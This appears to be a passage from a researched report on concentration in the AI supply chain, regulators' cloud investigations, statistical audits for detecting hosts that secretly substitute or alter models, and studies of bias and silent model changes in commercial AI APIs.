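A chokepoint is a company whose failure or refusal to supply would affect many others. To look for chokepoints, Cen and colleagues used a program that sorts organisations into groups with many links in common. The program grouped OpenAI with Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, and Anthropic with Amazon, Salesforce and Palantir. They then counted how many organisations outside its group each organisation was linked to. Google had the most, with 574, followed by OpenAI with 496, Microsoft with 459, Nvidia with 443 and Anthropic with 350.

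The totals don't show that the leading company is much further ahead in chips than in models. When Cen and colleagues repeated the exercise for computing and hardware alone, Nvidia had 165 outside links and AMD, in second place, had 48. For models, OpenAI had 213, Google 177 and Anthropic 168. Nvidia therefore looks much more like a chokepoint than any single model developer, although a count of links can't show whether customers could manage without it.

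Another measure counts the organisations that a company reaches in one or two steps. In supply relationships, Together AI reaches 877 organisations, nearly as many as Anthropic's 924, although it has a third as many direct connections. A supplier scores highly on this measure if just one of its customers is very well connected, even if that customer passes nothing on.

One of Cen and colleagues' examples shows how misleading this can be. Their diagram of the companies that OpenAI supplies with models links OpenAI to Google Cloud, and Google Cloud to Adobe. But the source for the second link is a Google announcement from October 2025 about customers of Google's own models, a year before OpenAI's models came to Google Cloud. Both links may be accurate, but together they don't show that Adobe uses anything from OpenAI.

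The map's individual links are more reliable than the map as a whole. For example, it records that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, got access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft, and anyone can check this against the linked source. An investigator trying to find out which companies might be behind a product could save a lot of searching by starting with the map.

Some links also reveal customers with unusual influence. ASML, which makes machines for chip factories, invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral for a stake of about 11%. It also got a seat on a committee that advises on Mistral's strategy, and the two companies are exploring the use of Mistral's models in ASML's products. If one of those models went wrong, ASML would have little trouble getting answers, whereas a small recruitment company would have no committee seat to help it.

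### What the map leaves out

The map doesn't measure revenue, traffic or deal size. A customer that sends a billion requests a month counts the same as one that ran a small trial, if both relationships appear in the same number of months. In February 2026, some reports put Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI at up to $100 billion and others at about $20 billion, but both figures produce the same link.

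Cen and colleagues expect shares of revenue to be more concentrated than shares of links. This seems likely, since the largest suppliers probably also have the largest contracts.

The data leave out private arrangements. This is a serious gap for studying accountability, because a company that quietly builds its product on a rented model has no reason to issue a press release. Most of the documents are in English, and three outlets (Yahoo Finance, TechCrunch and VentureBeat) supply nearly half of the extracted relationships. About 80% of the monthly links are each based on a single document. Companies can also exaggerate in press releases, and a "strategic partnership" may involve very little collaboration.

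### What the authorities found

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can require companies to produce internal data, so it could study what the map leaves out. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) examined cloud services, on which British customers spent £10.5 billion in 2024. Microsoft and Amazon each had 30% to 40% of the market for cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area combined. Google came third with 5% to 10%.

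The CMA published ranges to protect confidential figures, but they are enough to estimate the same index. At the bottom of the ranges, the three companies alone contribute 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.0025, or about 0.18, which is equivalent to five or six equal companies. At the top of the ranges, the equivalent is three. This shows how concentrated a market can be when the shares measure business instead of publicity, but it doesn't prove that the map's figure of 28 is too high, because cloud infrastructure is a different market from AI models.

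The CMA also found that less than 1% of customers switch cloud provider in a year. Many customers told the CMA that moving would cost more than it was worth, partly because providers charged them to take their data out and partly because each cloud has its own features and interfaces. Microsoft and Amazon had also earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, which competition would normally have eroded. Together, these findings are good evidence that many customers are stuck, although low switching alone could mean that they are happy.

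They concern cloud services in general, however, and the CMA concluded that AI had not yet changed competition in the cloud much. Selling access to models was a relatively small part of the cloud companies' business, and AI was rarely the deciding factor in a customer's choice of cloud. The CMA expected both to change. Anthropic's sales through cloud marketplaces have grown enormously since the CMA's decision in July 2025, so this part of the analysis may already be out of date.

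In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships between cloud companies and model developers: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. By the time FTC staff reported a year later, the three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the partnerships, according to the FTC, and were also developing their own models.

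Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, argued that such partnerships can lock developers in and deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI. FTC staff also found that the partnerships gave cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others might not have. Anthropic later conceded a similar point about its own prices and terms in its draft prospectus.

The FTC's investigation was a study, so its report didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Two of the five commissioners dissented from part of the report, according to the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). Ferguson became chairman a few days later. In August, *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Troutman, still described the report's significance under the new administration as uncertain. Since then, Microsoft has given up its exclusive rights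 to OpenAI's models, so some of what the report describes has changed.

### What Britain has done since

The CMA's investigators recommended that it consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose rules on their conduct. In March 2026, the CMA accepted voluntary changes from both companies instead.

*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by October AWS and Microsoft had dropped the fees for customers who move their data to another provider and begun connecting their data centres directly to those of rivals. The CMA still wanted it to be easier to manage logins across several clouds and to move systems between them. It plans another review in spring 2027 and hasn't ruled out a full investigation. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use*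 (2026), it was collecting further evidence from developers until 3 December.

In October, the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, including Windows and Office. One of the CMA's first questions would be whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft disagrees and says its products are open to rivals. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final ruling.

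### How far the evidence goes

The case that control is concentrated is strongest for cloud infrastructure, because two companies have most of the market and the CMA had access to their accounts. For chips, the map strongly suggests that control is concentrated in Nvidia, but it doesn't include evidence about how easily customers could switch.

The case is weaker for models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are clearly at the centre of the publicly reported network, but they compete with each other, and a customer can also rent an open-weight model from one of several hosts. The map doesn't show how hard it is to replace one model with another, and the authorities didn't measure it. An application maker can quickly connect its software to another model, but rewriting the prompts and checking that the new model rates applicants fairly could take much longer.

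Britain's experience also gives some support to the idea that concentration can make regulation easier. The CMA obtained lower fees for a large part of the market by negotiating with only two companies. These changes help customers leave a supplier, but they don't give anyone a right to an explanation. A recruitment company that can move its data for free may get better answers from its host by threatening to leave, provided it can tell when something is wrong with the service.

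## Tests of whether a service runs the model it names

A recruitment company that suspects its host of running a cheaper model than the one it names has little evidence to check. Each API reply contains the model's answer, usually with the model's name and a token count. But the host's software fills in the name, so it would be the same whichever model produced the answer. Asking the model for its name isn't reliable either, because the host can add an instruction about what name to give.

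The remaining evidence is the text of the answers. Because the model chooses tokens partly at random, one strange rating proves nothing, and even an honest host will rarely return the same long answer twice. A tester therefore has to collect many answers and compare them with answers from a trusted copy of the model.

### Differences with an innocent explanation

Two services can run the same model and produce noticeably different text. One may have compressed the weights to save money. It may also use a different *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, or add its own instructions before the customer's prompt.

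Some differences between a service and the model it names are accidental faults. Zhu, Ye and colleagues checked a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). A test that compares answers character by character flagged the model every time, because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer. Once they restored the space, the test flagged it in only about a fifth of trials. They also cite a bug report about LM Studio, a program for running models, whose server ignored the name of the requested model when only one model was running, so a user could get the wrong model by accident.

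In model substitution, a host advertises one model and serves a different or altered one under its name. Compressing a model counts as substitution if the host charges for the full version and doesn't disclose the compression, but not if it openly sells the compressed version. The answers could be identical in both cases, so a tester also has to know what the host promised.

### Comparing two sets of answers

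Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a *two-sample test*, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. It works as follows:

1. The tester chooses some prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. The tester runs the published weights and collects ten continuations of each fragment, 250 in all. The endpoint supplies another 250 with the same settings.
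3. A program takes two continuations of the same fragment and works out the share of positions at which they have the same character. This measure of similarity is called a *string kernel*.
4. The program combines the similarities into one number, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). In symbols, MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]. Here x and x′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, y and y′ are two endpoint answers, k is the similarity, and E means the average.
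5. The tester repeats the comparison 1,000 times with reference answers on both sides, to see how large the MMD gets by chance. The *p-value* is the share of these runs in which it was at least as large as it was for the endpoint.

Suppose two reference answers agree at 10% of positions on average, two endpoint answers at 12%, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer at 9.5%. The MMD is 0.10 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.095 = 0.03. If only four of the 1,000 runs reached 0.03, the p-value would be 0.004, and chance would be a poor explanation. If the endpoint ran the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about 10% and the MMD would be about zero.

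Counting the positions where two texts match is a crude way to compare them, but it suits small samples. A test that looked for identical answers would be stricter, but it would need far more answers because long ones almost never repeat. In simulations with ten answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model with a median success rate of 77.4%. They detected every swap between models from different families but had more trouble with closely related models, telling the small Llama 3.1 from the large one only about 75% of the time.

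### Nine hosts in 2024

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models at nine companies. They accepted either of two common levels of precision, so that a host wouldn't fail for ordinary compression to 16 bits. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's four. At the test's 1% false-alarm rate, 31 endpoints running the named models would produce about 0.3 failures on average, so chance can't explain the result. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

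The test measures how different the answers are but not why. Answers from Perplexity's copy of the smaller Llama 3 differed from those produced by Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. But they looked like less varied versions of the real model's answers, and an unusual setting could have caused that. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any technique that might change the output, and one of them, Together AI, passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that the company didn't see the results before publication.

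These results are out of date, since the models are obsolete and one of the nine companies closed its service that August. But they showed that outsiders could check a host cheaply and without its permission.

The later test by Zhu and colleagues is harder for a dishonest host to detect. The tester sends 100 ordinary chat prompts, each only once, and generates 100 answers to each prompt with a trusted copy of the model. A program scores every answer by how unlikely its tokens were and ranks the endpoint's answer among the other 100. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answers should land at all ranks equally often, whereas a different model's answers will cluster at some ranks. This test works better against hosts that use the cheaper model only some of the time. But it usually misses compression to 8 bits, and it requires weights that the tester can download, so it doesn't work for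 Claude or GPT models.

### Unofficial resellers

The most worrying results come from unofficial resellers. OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve some countries, including China, and these resellers sell access there. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls them shadow APIs. They sell access to proprietary models through their own accounts and don't document where they get it. OpenRouter doesn't count as one, because it discloses its routes.

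A search that started from the published code of papers at two AI conferences found 17 such services, which 187 academic papers had used. Individuals who hadn't disclosed a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. Four had closed by the time the paper reporting the search was finished.

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three popular resellers in depth, using eight models from each, for a total of 24 endpoints. Their main tool was LLMmap, which *fingerprints* a model by sending it a set of questions and finding the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Two resellers' endpoints advertised as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. One advertised as GPT-4o mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, another small model.

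How far this result can be trusted depends on how often LLMmap wrongly flags honest endpoints. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. That rate would produce fewer than one false alarm, on average, among 24 honest endpoints. But when Fang, Feng and colleagues, who developed a rival test, tried LLMmap on 16 genuine endpoints, it flagged five (*KBF*, 2026). At that rate, it would flag seven or eight of 24 honest endpoints.

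Two of the 11 mismatches also make little commercial sense, because the service appeared to run a more expensive model than the one it named (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini), so some of the 11 are probably errors. The two GPT-5 endpoints that resembled a small open-weight model are much harder to explain as errors, especially as both also failed the two-sample test.

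The most striking gap in the audit was on a test of medical questions, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. This gap isn't evidence of substitution, because all three resellers' endpoints matched the fingerprint of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. If so, a customer could have confirmed that the model was genuine and still received wrong answers to more than half of the medical questions.

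A reseller's price showed no relation to its loss of accuracy across the 24 endpoints, although that is a small sample for detecting one.

The results apply to three resellers and can't be extended to the other 14, let alone to Amazon or Microsoft. A fingerprint match doesn't prove which model answered. It also can't show that the reseller meant to deceive anyone, because the reseller may have bought access from someone else who swapped the model.

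### Diverting only some requests

A careful cheat would send only some requests to the cheaper model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call this dilution and work out how many queries a tester needs to catch it. Suppose a host diverts 5% of requests at random, and the tester recognises a diverted reply half the time and never raises a false alarm:

- The chance that one query exposes the host is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%.
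- The chance that n queries all miss is 0.975 to the power n.
- For a 95% chance of at least one detection, this must be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.975, which is about 118.3.

The tester therefore needs 119 queries. If the host diverted only 1% of requests, the tester would need 598.

The assumption of no false alarms matters because if just 1% of an honest host's replies looked suspicious, 119 queries would produce at least one suspicious reply about 70% of the time. The tester would then have to check whether there were more suspicious replies than an honest host would produce, which takes more queries. Halving the share of queries diverted roughly doubles the number needed when the two models are easy to tell apart, and quadruples it when they are very similar.

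A host might also divert requests selectively rather than at random, using the cheaper model only for long prompts or only when its machines are busy. A tester who sent short questions at a quiet time would not detect this, however many they sent, while applicants with long CVs got the cheaper model.

### Three tests from 2026

Fang and colleagues' test, KBF, uses questions about obscure figures. Most models get common facts right, and a model's guesses about very obscure ones keep changing. For some questions between these extremes, one model consistently gives the same answer, often a wrong one, while other models answer differently. The tester collects such answers from the developer's official API and counts how often the suspect endpoint's answers differ.

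Zhang, Zhang and Qin developed IRIS, which tests a service by prompting it for random digits or numbers. Language models are poor at producing these, and each model's output has its own pattern. A program learns the patterns of the advertised model and of likely substitutes, and the tester runs a small pilot to find out how many queries the full test will need.

The third test, described in *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), is for coding agents, where the provider controls many settings that an API customer would normally choose. The tester first lists the settings the provider may use, such as reasoning on or off, and records how the genuine model behaves in each. The tester rejects the provider's claim only if no single permitted setting can explain all the evidence.

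| | KBF | IRIS | CertClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester sends | 105 to 681 factual questions, depending on the model | 80 short requests in the main experiment | Six coding runs, plus extra questions |
| What the tester needs first | Answers from the official API | Samples from the advertised model and likely substitutes | Samples from the advertised model in every permitted setting |
| What it assumes about an honest provider | Its answers vary no more than the official API's | Its answers vary no more than the reference's | It uses one of the listed settings throughout |
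| What it can detect | A different model; partial diversion, if large enough | A different model, the share diverted and the likely substitute | A different model, including most altered copies of the advertised one |
| Known weakness | False alarms when reasoning settings change | False alarms when reasoning settings change; trouble with close relatives | Some blends of the advertised model with a relative |

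Fang and colleagues tested KBF on 16 models. It detected all 155 swaps to a model that was cheaper or in the same price range, and raised no false alarms in the 16 cases where the host ran the model it named. When a host diverted only some requests to a low-cost model, the diverted share had to reach between 15% and 34% before KBF could detect it 95% of the time, and up to 55% if the substitute was of similar quality. A host that diverted 5% of requests would probably go undetected.

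They also tested 28 endpoints on commercial reselling platforms and flagged seven, two of them only narrowly. Six of the seven were supposed to be Claude models. Answers from one reseller's Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the official answers 47.9% of the time, whereas the official answers differed from one another 4.3% of the time. On seven platforms that sold the same Claude models at two prices, the cheaper versions failed more often. The finding that price didn't matter came from comparing different resellers and models, so it doesn't necessarily contradict this result.

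IRIS detected 30% diversion 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. These figures exclude about a fifth of the model pairs, which were too similar to separate reliably. Zhang and colleagues also used IRIS to compare hosts that were supposed to run the same open-weight model, and could tell 14 of 15 pairs of hosts apart. They attribute this to compression and differences in the hosts' software. A test this sensitive could easily flag an honest host as dishonest.

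Lu and colleagues object that the older methods can flag a genuine model as a different one when only its settings have changed. When they switched off the reasoning of a genuine Qwen model, IRIS flagged it in every audit. With the model's official reasoning settings, KBF flagged it in 67.5% of audits. False alarms rose with more testing, from 23.7% with one batch of tasks to 37.0% with four, when Lu and colleagues compared honest services with a single reference setting. The extra evidence correctly showed that the settings were different, but the test counted this as proof of a different model.

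CertClaim kept to its 5% limit on false alarms in all 18 combinations of models, software and tasks, while KBF did so in 12 and IRIS in seven. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, CertClaim caught 97% of substitutes on average. However, before the first audit of a model, a tester needs 144 to 864 coding runs to cover six to nine permitted settings, with four to 16 batches of tasks for each. Someone also has to decide which settings are permitted. Lu and colleagues built their list from public information, and counted an official 8-bit version of the Qwen model as permitted but an official 4-bit version as a substitute, which a provider could reasonably dispute.

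Each of the three papers reports that its own method did best, so they can't all be taken at face value. Fang and colleagues had no false alarms from KBF under six sets of conditions, but they varied instructions, temperature and background documents, not the reasoning mode that later caused trouble. Nobody without a competing method seems to have compared all three.

Still, customers can partly verify what they receive. An application maker can detect when a host replaces a leading model with a much cheaper one, and KBF's API fees for this were at most $0.67 per audit, not counting the preparation of the questions. The maker should ask the host about its settings before accusing it.

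The applicant is worse off because they can't access the endpoint, and a later test can't show which model rated their CV. When the developer of a private model sells it directly, there is also no independent copy to compare it with. If the developer served a cheaper version to everyone without disclosing it, comparing the service with the official API would not detect the change, because both would be running the cheaper version.

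### Hidden tokens

A provider can overcharge without changing the text it returns. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers often hide these steps but charge for them as tokens. Suppose a model writes 1,500 hidden tokens for each of the 10,000 CVs it rates, and the provider reports 2,000 per CV. The application maker then pays for five million tokens that don't exist, which comes to $75 at the hypothetical price of $15 per million.

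*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that no test of the answers can detect this. A customer can count the visible tokens and notice if the hidden ones suddenly double, but the cause might be harder CVs that need more reasoning. Only the company that ran the model has the evidence, so the remedy has to come from its computers.

### Proof from the company that runs the model

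One approach is *verifiable computation*, in which a company proves that it ran a particular calculation without revealing everything that went into it. In IMMACULATE, this works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a *commitment* to its model, a short code calculated from the weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but the provider can't later swap them without breaking the match.
2. While answering each request, the provider records information about the model's choice of each token. It sends the customer a commitment to this record along with the answer.
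3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. Only after receiving an answer does the auditor reveal who they are and demand a proof.
4. The provider repeats the calculation at full precision, following the same choices of tokens. It then proves how far the recorded figures were from the exact ones, and that the answer and the token count fit the record.

The third step deters cheating because the provider must commit itself before it knows which requests the auditor will check. The fourth step allows for small differences because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. Runs of the named model produce very few large differences, a compressed model produces more, and a different model produces many more.

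The chance of catching a provider is calculated in the same way as for diverted requests, because the auditor checks a random sample. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check detects only 1% of the bad replies, auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of catching it. In tests, Guo and colleagues detected 42% to 99% of replies from a smaller model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of replies from a model compressed to 8 bits when the provider had promised 16.

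Keeping the records slowed the service by 1% or less, but each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. Proving 3,000 requests would therefore take as much running time as answering 1.2 million to 2.7 million. That is less than 0.3% of the daily work of a company that handles a billion requests a day, but 12 to 27 days' work for a small host that handles 100,000. Small hosts might therefore find it hardest to prove that they ran the model they named, and they might also be the most tempted to substitute another model.

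The evidence that IMMACULATE detects overbilling is also weaker than the evidence that it detects substitution. Guo and colleagues argue mathematically that inflating the token count is a form of running the wrong model, but they didn't test overbilling separately. They present the method as an alternative to trusted hardware, but their prototype produced its proofs inside a protected area of an ordinary processor, so anyone relying on those proofs would have to trust the processor. Proofs based on cryptography alone would remove that need but require much more computation.

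The other approach is to run the model itself on secure hardware, in a trusted execution environment. If the program there also counts the tokens, the hardware's certificate can verify the token count on the bill. This protects every request instead of a sample. Guo and colleagues cite a measurement of about 20% performance overhead on Nvidia's H100 chips. They add that the necessary features exist only on certain Nvidia hardware, so a company that runs models on Google's or Amazon's own chips would have to redesign its systems.

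*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a less demanding compromise that needs the provider's help mainly at the start. An auditor chooses a secret list of words for each model and trains a small add-on that makes the model use them slightly more often, but only in the summary of its reasoning that some services show beside the answer. The auditor can later check the summary for those words without seeing the provider's logs. However, a provider could write the summary with the advertised model and the answer with a cheaper one, so the check would not show which model had rated an applicant, and it does not address hidden tokens.

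All of these remedies depend on the company that runs the model, which has little reason to cooperate unless customers or regulators insist. A router could pass along a proof but couldn't produce one, because it doesn't run the model.

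## Experiments on bias and on models that change after purchase

A host can run exactly the model it advertises and still sell a faulty service, because the model may work badly for some people. Such a fault affects a job applicant, for example, only if it carries over into the recruitment software and the application maker doesn't find and correct it.

### Face analysis in 2018

The best-known test of a shared AI service is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which examined whether APIs that guess a person's gender from a photograph worked equally well for everyone. Two existing collections of test photographs couldn't show this, because 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped them by gender and skin type, and sent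 them to services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++.

The services misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

An overall error rate can hide a gap like this. Suppose darker-skinned women make up a fifth of the people in a test, and a service misclassifies 31% of them and 3% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is 0.2 × 31% + 0.8 × 3% = 8.6%. A customer who saw only that rate would know that the service is right about 91% of the time, but not that darker-skinned women account for nearly three-quarters of the errors.

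A year later, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three services in *Actionable Auditing* and added two more, Amazon and Kairos. All three original companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.50%, although their overall error rates were 8.66% and 6.60%.

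The publicity probably helped, but the follow-up study can't prove it, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos the year before and the three original companies might have been improving their services anyway. Those three companies also knew how the first test worked, so some of their improvement may be specific to the kind of photograph it used.

Customers who had built products on the three services received both the fault and the corrections, without necessarily knowing about either. Neither study tested those products, so the studies don't show how many people the fault affected.

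### Faults a customer could have avoided

Lewicki and colleagues ran two experiments on services that give customers different amounts of control. The first used Microsoft's Azure AutoML, which trains many models on a customer's data and recommends the one that predicts best. The researchers gave it three datasets, on income, credit and reoffending, and compared the recommended model with the fairest one it had trained.

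Lewicki and colleagues measured fairness with the *demographic parity difference*, the gap between groups in how often a model gives a particular result. If a model approves loans for 70% of men and 58% of women, the difference is 12 percentage points. On the credit data, the recommended model showed up to 12% more disparity between men and women than an available alternative. Fairer alternatives were often only slightly less accurate.

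Azure's customers could choose one of those alternatives if they thought to look. Google's equivalent service gave customers only the final model, so they couldn't make the same correction.

The 12% figure is the largest gap in the experiment, not a typical one. Some of it may be luck, because the fairest of many models on one set of data may not be the fairest on the next. Demographic parity also doesn't account for who would repay a loan, so a bank might reasonably prefer another measure. Lewicki and colleagues criticise IBM's platform for offering only one measure of fairness, whatever the customer's purpose.

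The second experiment tested four APIs that estimate age from a photograph. The table gives each API's average error in years and the range across four groups, labelled in the data as Asian, Black, Indian and white.

| Service | All ages | Under 60 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2–9.2 | 4.7–6.3 | 15.7–20.0 |
| Baidu | 5.3–7.9 | 3.7–5.5 | 10.8–15.7 |
| Face++ | 6.7–8.7 | 6.1–9.1 | 7.0–9.4 |
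| Microsoft | 5.2–5.9 | 3.4–4.3 | 9.2–11.2 |

Lewicki and colleagues saw no obvious differences between racial groups until they also divided people by age. The largest error was for Asian people aged 60 and over, whose ages Amazon's service got wrong by almost 20 years on average. But most of the gap comes from age alone, and a customer would have found it by comparing older people with younger ones, without considering race.

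Face++ has a different weakness, which does depend on the combination of age and ethnicity. For children under 15, its average error was 3.2 years for Asian children but between 11.4 and 13.6 years for the other groups. The service might therefore be useless to a website for children, but a travel club for pensioners would do better with it than with any of the other three services.

### Why a supplier can't test every use

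A supplier that doesn't know who its customers are has to guess which differences matter. Lewicki and colleagues point out that they could equally have examined people with facial tattoos, glasses or headwear. Ten such yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, so a supplier that wanted 100 photographs of each would need 102,400. Twenty characteristics produce more than a million combinations.

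Lewicki and colleagues cite research showing that object-recognition services were also worse at identifying household items common in some regions and in low-income communities. Other services, such as the beauty scoring sold by Baidu and Face++, have no correct answer to test against. Face++ returned one score from a supposed male perspective and another from a female one.

Suppliers and customers can define fairness differently. Lewicki and colleagues describe a study of recruitment vendors in which every vendor that made a concrete claim about fairness referred to an American guideline, the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If a product selects 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio is 76%, so the product fails. Neither the EU nor Britain has an equivalent rule, so a British employer may be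 relying on a test that doesn't match its legal duties.

A supplier can test the obvious uses of its service, even though it can't test every use. For example, anyone selling age estimates could have checked how well they worked for older people.

Lewicki and colleagues want customers to test services before buying, because customers know their own circumstances better than providers do. Testing is practical for an application maker with access to an API, but much harder for an employer buying finished recruitment software, since vendors often limit outsiders to a demonstration. Even the application maker may have too little data. If it tests 50 CVs from one group and finds errors in 10%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

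An application maker that does find a fault usually has to work around it or change supplier, because it can't repair the model.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A customer's test results can also go out of date. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. In the best-known task, each model was told to think step by step and decide whether a number was prime. Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what guessing would achieve, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

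The first version of the paper tested only primes, and the fall looked even worse. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 identified 97.6% of them in March and 2.4% in June.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a test in which the right answer is always "yes" can't show whether a model can do the task or just tends to say "yes". They tested both versions on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". Neither version was working out the answer. In one response, the March version correctly listed the possible factors, then stated without checking that none of them divided the number.

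On this view, GPT-4's behavior had changed without any loss of ability. Models acquire their abilities mainly in the long, expensive first stage of training, which companies don't repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it can change which abilities a model displays.

Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers of their own. Their breakdown of GPT-4's answers gives these results:

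| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes identified correctly | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites identified correctly | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| Average length of answer | 638 characters | 4 characters |

The 70.4% may show only that the March version recognised easy cases, so the criticism largely stands. More than 80% of the composites in the range tested are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which is often obvious from the last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded these easy cases by removing every number with a factor below 30.

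A change in how a model presents its answers can harm a customer as much as a loss of ability. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the June version added text around the code, and that nobody had checked whether the code was correct. A person can delete the extra text in seconds, but software that passes the answer straight to another program may stop working.

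A change can also be harder to notice. For example, recruitment software might label applicants an "Excellent Match" if a model scores them at least 7 out of 10. If an update lowers every score by half a point, the ranking stays the same, so a test of the model's ability might not reveal a problem. But everyone who would have scored at least 7 but less than 7.5 loses the label.

Willison (2023), a software developer, doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker but asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed without documentation. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, observe that AI systems tend to get worse silently instead of crashing. GPT-4 did have a version selector, contrary to their claim. Chen and colleagues tested two dated versions that OpenAI offered side by side, so API customers could have kept the March version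 for a while.

### How often current services change

Few customers could afford to repeat a large test every day, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to detect a change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used the fact that some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Their method works as follows:

1. Every hour, the tester sends the endpoint the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply.
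2. The tester records the probabilities, which vary slightly even when nothing has changed.
3. A program compares the averages of two neighbouring sets of 24 replies. It reports a change only if the difference is large and far outside the endpoint's normal variation.

Over more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them, or about one change per endpoint every 14 months. The table covers providers with more than ten endpoints in the study.

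| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's endpoints had no suspected changes, compared with about six expected at the average rate. This suggests that a provider can keep a service stable if it wants to. Microsoft's Azure had two suspected changes across four endpoints, one of them to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

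Chauvin and colleagues emphasise that 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be more stable. But about 80% of the endpoints belonged to companies that host such models, so most of the changes would probably have affected open-weight models even if they changed no more often than other models.

The method doesn't show what changed or whether the answers got worse. New hardware can also trigger a detection, and one detected change was probably only a superficial difference in how the service labelled its tokens. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

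Many APIs don't return probabilities. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that uses prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely reply. At the lowest temperature, an unchanged model picks one of the two at random. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then always gives the same reply. The tester sends five such prompts three times each. If the ties still hold, the chance of getting three identical replies is 1 in 4 for one prompt and 1 in 1,024 for all five.

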